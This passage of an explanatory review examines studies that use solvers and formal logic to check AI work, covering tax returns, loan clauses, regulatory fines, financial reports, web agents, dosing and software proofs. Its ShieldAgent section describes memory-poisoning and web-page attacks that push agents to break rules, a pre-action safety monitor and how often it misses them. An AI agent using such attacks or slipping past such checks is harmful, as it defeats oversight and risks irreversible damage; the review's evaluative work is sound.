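| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | not tested | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Writing the tax rules once as a program and testing that program worked clearly better than working out each return separately, even for models released in autumn 2026. The researchers' repair method matters less. It fixed GPT-5.5's program, but both Claude models did better with ordinary debugging, in which the model sees the test results and revises the program as it likes. For the 2024 forms, GPT-6's program needed no repair, and ordinary debugging made it worse.

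The paper emphasizes the contrast between 66% without a program and 100% with one, but the two figures may come from different sets of tax returns. The scores without a program are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with a set of 50 returns, and those with a program are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with a set of 40.

A perfect score also doesn't mean that the program is right for every taxpayer. The program has separate branches for different kinds of taxpayer. The returns used for repair covered only 44% of these branches, and the final test covered about 73%.

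To look for errors that the returns might not reveal, Han and colleagues took 50 random cells from a program written by Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each matched an existing reference program. They succeeded for 43, and Opus had made a mistake in six of the other seven. In the last, Opus was right and the reference program was wrong. The reference gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 allowance where the instructions specify $200,000, so an auditor who treated it as the law would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

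### Loan agreements

Lenders also apply the same rules repeatedly. A loan agreement may require the borrower to keep its debt at or below three times its yearly earnings. Every quarter, somebody checks the borrower's new figures against this limit and calculates how close they are to breaking it. If debt is $280 million and earnings are $100 million, the borrower complies. It could take on another $20 million of debt, or its earnings could fall by 6.7%, before it reached the limit.

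In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained small models to write each such clause once as a formula, so that Z3 can do the calculations every quarter. A bank can run small models on its own computers, which keeps its clients' figures private. The second stage of training needed no correct formulas to copy, because each clause states the limit to test against. For a limit of 3.0, Z3 tests whether a formula accepts ratios of 2.94 and 3.0 and rejects 3.06, and the model earns a reward for each test its formula passes.

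A trained model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 94.8% of 2,527 questions about 143 clauses. Before training, the same model scored 64.8% when it read the clause and answered directly, and the best larger model that read the clauses scored 88.8%. Training and Z3 improved the small model's score most on questions about the size of the earnings cushion, from 34.1% to 95.0%. Hall and Eiers also used the formulas to check other models' answers, and caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the errors.

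The test was probably easier than a bank's real work. The researchers kept only clauses that two other models had interpreted identically, which removed many ambiguous ones, and they created the borrowers' figures themselves. They compared their system only with open models, so the results don't show how it compares with the best commercial ones.

Their most useful finding for a checker is that one in eight formulas that gave the right answer for every set of figures in the test was still wrong for other figures or dates. The researchers found these errors by using Z3 to compare each formula with a reference over all permitted values. A bank has no reference, so they propose training two models separately and using a formula without review only if Z3 proves that both models' versions are equivalent. An analyst would handle the rest. The two models could still share a mistake, as with any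 redundant translation.

### Fines from Taiwan's financial regulator

In the tax and loan studies, the solver calculates an amount. In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) instead use the solver Z3 to find out why a company's conduct broke the rules and what the company would have to change. They study 87 cases in which Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission penalized a company. A language model translates the relevant provisions and the facts of each case into formulas.

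One case concerns an insurer whose own capital was 111.09% of the amount used to measure its risk. The law divides insurers into four levels:

| Capital ratio | Level | Required measures |
|---|---|---|
| 200% or more | 1 | None |
| 150% to under 200% | 2 | Submit an improvement plan and carry it out |
| 50% to under 150% | 3 | The same, plus removing the persons responsible and getting approval for certain asset decisions |
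| Under 50%, or negative net worth | 4 | Stricter measures |

The insurer was at level 3 and had submitted a plan but not carried it out. To test for a violation, the system adds the statement "there is no penalty" to the law and the facts. Z3 finds that these can't all be true together, which proves that the formulas require a penalty, and returns the conflicting statements.

To find a remedy, the system keeps the law fixed and lets the facts change. Z3 then searches for the fewest changes to the facts that would avoid a penalty. Here it changed one fact, from "plan not carried out" to "plan carried out".

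That advice may leave out necessary steps, because the system leaves open any fact that the case does not mention. Z3 could treat it as true that the insurer had already removed the responsible persons and obtained approval for its assets. If the insurer hadn't done both, carrying out the plan would not be enough. Under the published formulas, raising the capital ratio to 200% would also count as a single change, although it would cost the insurer far more. The method can weight changes differently, but someone has to choose the weights.

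#### How well it worked

The researchers reviewed the model's formulas themselves and judged them right at the first attempt in 75 of 87 cases (86.2%). They had the model revise the rest until they were satisfied. The problems were small, with an average of 13 variables and 31 constraints.

The paper also reports 100% accuracy at restoring compliance, against 33.3% for a language model without a solver. But Hsia and colleagues took the Z3 solver's own output as the correct answer, so Z3 could not score less than 100%. The comparison does show that the language model was poor at this task, since it labelled 50 of the 63 solvable cases impossible to fix. The claim that the solver is more than 100 times faster leaves out the time taken to write the formulas, which averages 37 seconds per case.

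A more serious problem for a compliance department is that if Z3 finds no violation, the system rewrites the formulas until it does. This is reasonable when a regulator has already decided the case, but a company can't use the procedure to find out whether it complies. All 87 companies in the study had broken the law, so the results don't show how often the system would report a violation by a company that had complied.

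### VERAFI: formal rules without a solver

In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) describe a system that answers questions about companies' financial reports. They used an automated reasoning product from AWS, their employer, to generate more than 80 rules about accounting, disclosure and arithmetic. One rule defines the current ratio as current assets divided by current liabilities. Another ranks a filing with the US securities regulator as the most authoritative source.

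The system puts the rules into the language model's prompt and instructs the model to check its own calculations against them. Despite the word "verified" in its full name, it does not test the answers with a solver, so nothing blocks an answer if the model fails to apply a rule or misapplies it.

| System | Answers judged factually correct |
|---|---|
| Document search only | 52.4% |
| With a calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
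| With the rules in the prompt as well | 94.7% |

The paper reports an 81% relative improvement, from 52.4% to 94.7%. Nearly all of it came from the calculator and the other tools. The rules added 4.3 percentage points, and even that gain is doubtful because the test may have had only 21 questions. The paper doesn't state the number, but for every search method tested, the share of questions with a relevant document among the top three results is a multiple of 1/21. If there were 21 questions, 4.3 points is less than one full answer.

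The prompt with the rules also differed in other ways, such as asking for a concise professional analysis, so the rules may not have caused the whole difference. An older Claude model did the scoring, and its judgements could easily vary by that much. Akinfaderin and Subramanian present VERAFI as a deployable solution for financial institutions, but this is a vendor's claim about a method that uses its own product. To support it, they would need a larger set of questions, human graders and a comparison with the same rules written in plain English by an accountant.

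## Evidence from safety rules, medicine and software

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by clicking buttons on a website or changing files. A tax office can correct a wrong bill, but the damage may be impossible to undo if an agent deletes a customer database. Because checking the agent's final answer would come too late, a safety check has to test each action before the agent carries it out.

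### Testing an action against rules

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, describe a program that does this for agents that use websites. It writes rules in linear temporal logic, the language in Newcomb and Ochoa's study of software requirements. The rules contain two kinds of predicate. Action predicates describe what the agent is about to do, and state predicates describe the situation. A company might have this rule, where G again means "always":

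G(deleteData -> (userConfirmed & backupExists))

Suppose an agent is about to click "Delete selected" on a page that lists 400 customers. The check has five steps:

1. The program maps the click to the action predicate deleteData.
2. It retrieves the rules about deletion and ignores the rest.
3. It finds out whether userConfirmed and backupExists are true, for instance by searching the earlier conversation.
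4. It tests each rule with these values.
5. It combines the results and allows or blocks the click.

Testing this rule is trivial once the values are known. The third step is the hard part because it requires deciding, for example, whether a user who wrote "clean up the old accounts" has confirmed the deletion of 400 records.

| Task | What performs it |
|---|---|
| Writing rules from a policy document | GPT-4o, with optional review by experts |
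| Deciding whether a state predicate is true | Searches, content-moderation services and two small trained models |
| Testing a rule | Model-checking code that the system generates |
| Allowing or blocking the action | A fixed formula with learned weights |

The final decision is not a proof either. Each rule has a weight, which the system learns from real or simulated runs labelled safe or unsafe. The probability of a situation is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it obeys. The program compares acting with not acting, and allows the action if

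P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the user can change. Suppose the deletion breaks one rule of weight w, while doing nothing breaks none. If the two probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, the difference is (1 − eʷ) / (1 + eʷ). That is −0.76 for a weight of 2 and −0.10 for a weight of 0.2. With ε set to −0.2, the program would block the first deletion and allow the second, although both break a rule.

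The researchers gave the rules weights because some of the extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would block too many harmless actions. This makes sense for rules that nobody has reviewed, but a company would probably want some rules, such as the one about backups, to be absolute. It could write its own software to block any action that ShieldAgent lists as breaking one of those rules.

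### What ShieldAgent caught and missed

The test used 960 instructions for agents in six web environments, including an online shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. For each instruction, the researchers collected one run that obeyed the policies and two in which an attack had made the agent break at least one rule. One attack planted misleading examples in the agent's memory and the other altered the web page. Human annotators reviewed the labels. (This design should give 2,880 runs, but the paper gives a total of 3,110 and in one place calls all of them unsafe.)

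The table averages the results for the two attacks. A false alarm is a safe run that the method flagged as unsafe, which the paper calls a false positive.

| Method | Accuracy | False alarms | Broken rules identified | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o prompt with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o checks every rule in turn | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
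| GuardAgent, an earlier model-based guard | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent's clearest advantage is that it identifies which rules the agent broke, which helps people correct the agent or the policy. The 11.3% in the abstract overstates its lead in accuracy, because that figure is a relative gain over checking every rule in turn. Its accuracy is 8 percentage points higher than that of GuardAgent, which did better on average than checking every rule. The claimed 58% cut in time is relative to the slowest method, but a single prompt takes about a fifth as long as ShieldAgent.

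ShieldAgent judged about 95% of safe runs and 91% of all runs correctly, so it must have missed at least 9% of the unsafe ones, though the results don't give that share directly. If half the runs were unsafe, it missed about 13% of them. Unsafe runs should be much rarer in ordinary use. If one run in a hundred were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about five out of six alarms would be false.

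In another test, ShieldAgent checked an agent's actions as the agent worked and sent it feedback. The average share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 45% to 64%. On the code-sharing site, it rose from 23% to 51%. Compliance was higher than with any other method, but on average more than a third of completed tasks still broke a rule. Some of these failures may be due to how the agent responded to the feedback rather than to violations that ShieldAgent missed. The scores leave out tasks the agent didn't complete, so they can't show whether the checks prevented legitimate work.

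The attacks were designed to make the agent break rules that the researchers had already extracted from the policies, so the test provides little evidence about harmful actions that no rule covers. The test also used only websites, so the results don't show how well such a check would protect people from a robot or an industrial machine. A newer model than GPT-4o might narrow the gap between a single prompt and ShieldAgent, or improve both.

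### Medical advice

Dosing limits seem well suited to a solver because they are numerical. Suppose a guideline allows 10 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, up to 400 mg. A parent writes that a child weighs 44 pounds, and a chatbot recommends 400 mg. The child weighs about 20 kg, so the limit is 200 mg. If the translation into logic records the weight as 44 kg, the formula gives a limit of 400 mg and the solver approves twice the permitted dose.

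Suppose the weight is right and the chatbot recommends 200 mg, but nobody has mentioned the child's kidneys. The solver should return Satisfiable, along with a case in which the child has kidney failure and must not take the drug. The application can then ask whether the child has kidney failure. If a language model added the premise "the child is otherwise healthy", the solver would return Valid and the application would have no reason to ask. Other parts of a guideline, such as advice to use a drug cautiously in frail patients, need a clinician's judgement from the start.

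Results from related fields are a poor guide to how often such errors would happen. VeriCoT's biomedical questions came with research abstracts rather than patients' records, HAIMEDA checks reports on damaged devices, and neither system was tested on advice about a patient's treatment.

### Safety requirements in engineering

Engineers usually write safety requirements in ordinary language, but a program can prove that software meets them only if they are in formal logic. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) summarizes 35 papers on translating requirements into formal logic. In one of the few industrial tests it covers, a language-processing tool called Req2Spec correctly formalized 71% of 222 requirements for car software at Bosch. Newcomb and Ochoa's newer models got about three quarters of their formulas right,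 but on different requirements, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether the technology has improved.

Formalization can also expose faults in the requirements themselves. Beg and colleagues mention a project on International Space Station control software that found errors in the English requirements. They also describe SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with an SMT solver to find conflicting requirements. In its test, it found about four fifths of the conflicts and reported no false ones.

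The survey concludes that language models are more reliable at writing assertions, which are single statements about one point in a program, than at writing full specifications, but its figures don't clearly support this. The tool Laurel generated just over half of the assertions needed to complete some proofs, while SpecGen produced verifiable specifications for 279 of 384 programs, or 73%. The tests used different programs and different measures of success, so they are not a controlled comparison. A verifiable specification can also be wrong, like the contract for sorting a list that a program can fulfil by returning an empty list.

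Once a requirement is written in logic, engineers can test a program against it with bounded model checking. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of a tool for this by its lead developer and two other researchers, explains the method. The tool writes out the program's first k steps as formulas. As in the refund case, a solver then searches for a counterexample, which shows how the program can violate the safety property.

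If the solver finds no counterexample, the program is safe for k steps, but it may fail later. For example, a counter that can hold numbers from 0 to 255 returns to 0 on its 256th increase, so a check of the first 100 increases would miss this. A related method, k-induction, can sometimes prove the program safe for any number of steps by also showing that any k safe steps in a row lead to another safe step.

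### The Anthropic and Theorem proofs

Software is easier to prove things about than a chatbot's answer because code is already formal. A compiled program consists of instructions with exact effects, so nobody has to translate it from English, although people still have to decide what to prove about it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification startup, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many generated inputs to find ones that crash it. These tests can expose bugs but can't try every input.

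According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned the expected outcome of existing tests into a property to prove. For any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a proof checker called Rocq rejected any that did not establish that property. The work took a few weeks.

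| Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
|---|---|
| 239 specified entry points | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running a single thread | Versions for other processors, or several threads at once |
| A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Behaviour of a real computer that differs from the model |
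| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that cause none of these |

Claude fixed bugs in some of the libraries. The proofs for those libraries apply to the repaired code, so users who still have the old version are not protected. The 239 entry points include only the successes, and Anthropic is also releasing specifications that Claude could not prove.

The choice of processor matters because compiling the same code for a different processor produces a different program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model. Zellic and V12 have nevertheless published what they believe is the first proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux.

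### Why people still have to choose the property

The property "does not crash" makes sense for almost any program, so the team could apply it to 123 libraries without specifying what each one was for. But a library that reads dates could turn 3 April into 4 March every time and still satisfy it. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026), a later study, addressed this kind of error. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. They break unwritten rules for how software should behave, so somebody has to write those rules down before anyone can prove that the bugs are absent.

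*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google project's proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal, including a proof that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. People guided an AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then worked on the proofs without help. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which were checked by the proof checker Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to review and trust, and a wrong definition in those lines could undermine many of the proofs.

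Choosing a property to prove involves several decisions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a formal verification company, give the example in *The proof is in the spec* of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations can be interrupted, and whether the computer can run out of memory. A proof based on the wrong choices can be flawless and still be irrelevant to the failure that users care about.

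A language model can also describe the wrong program. In a test that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data consistent across several computers. Claude returned little more than the published specification of the general algorithm. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models from leading language models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. The proofs about compiled libraries avoid this problem because they concern the code itself, though they still need an accurate model of the processor and of Linux.

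Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and always name the property proved. Keles also finds a bug report easier to trust than a proof, because a person can review the failure it describes, whereas a proof depends on definitions that are hard to check. When a solver checks a chatbot's answer, an employee can likewise judge a case that the solver returns, but a verdict of Valid comes only with a list of rules whose translation may be wrong.
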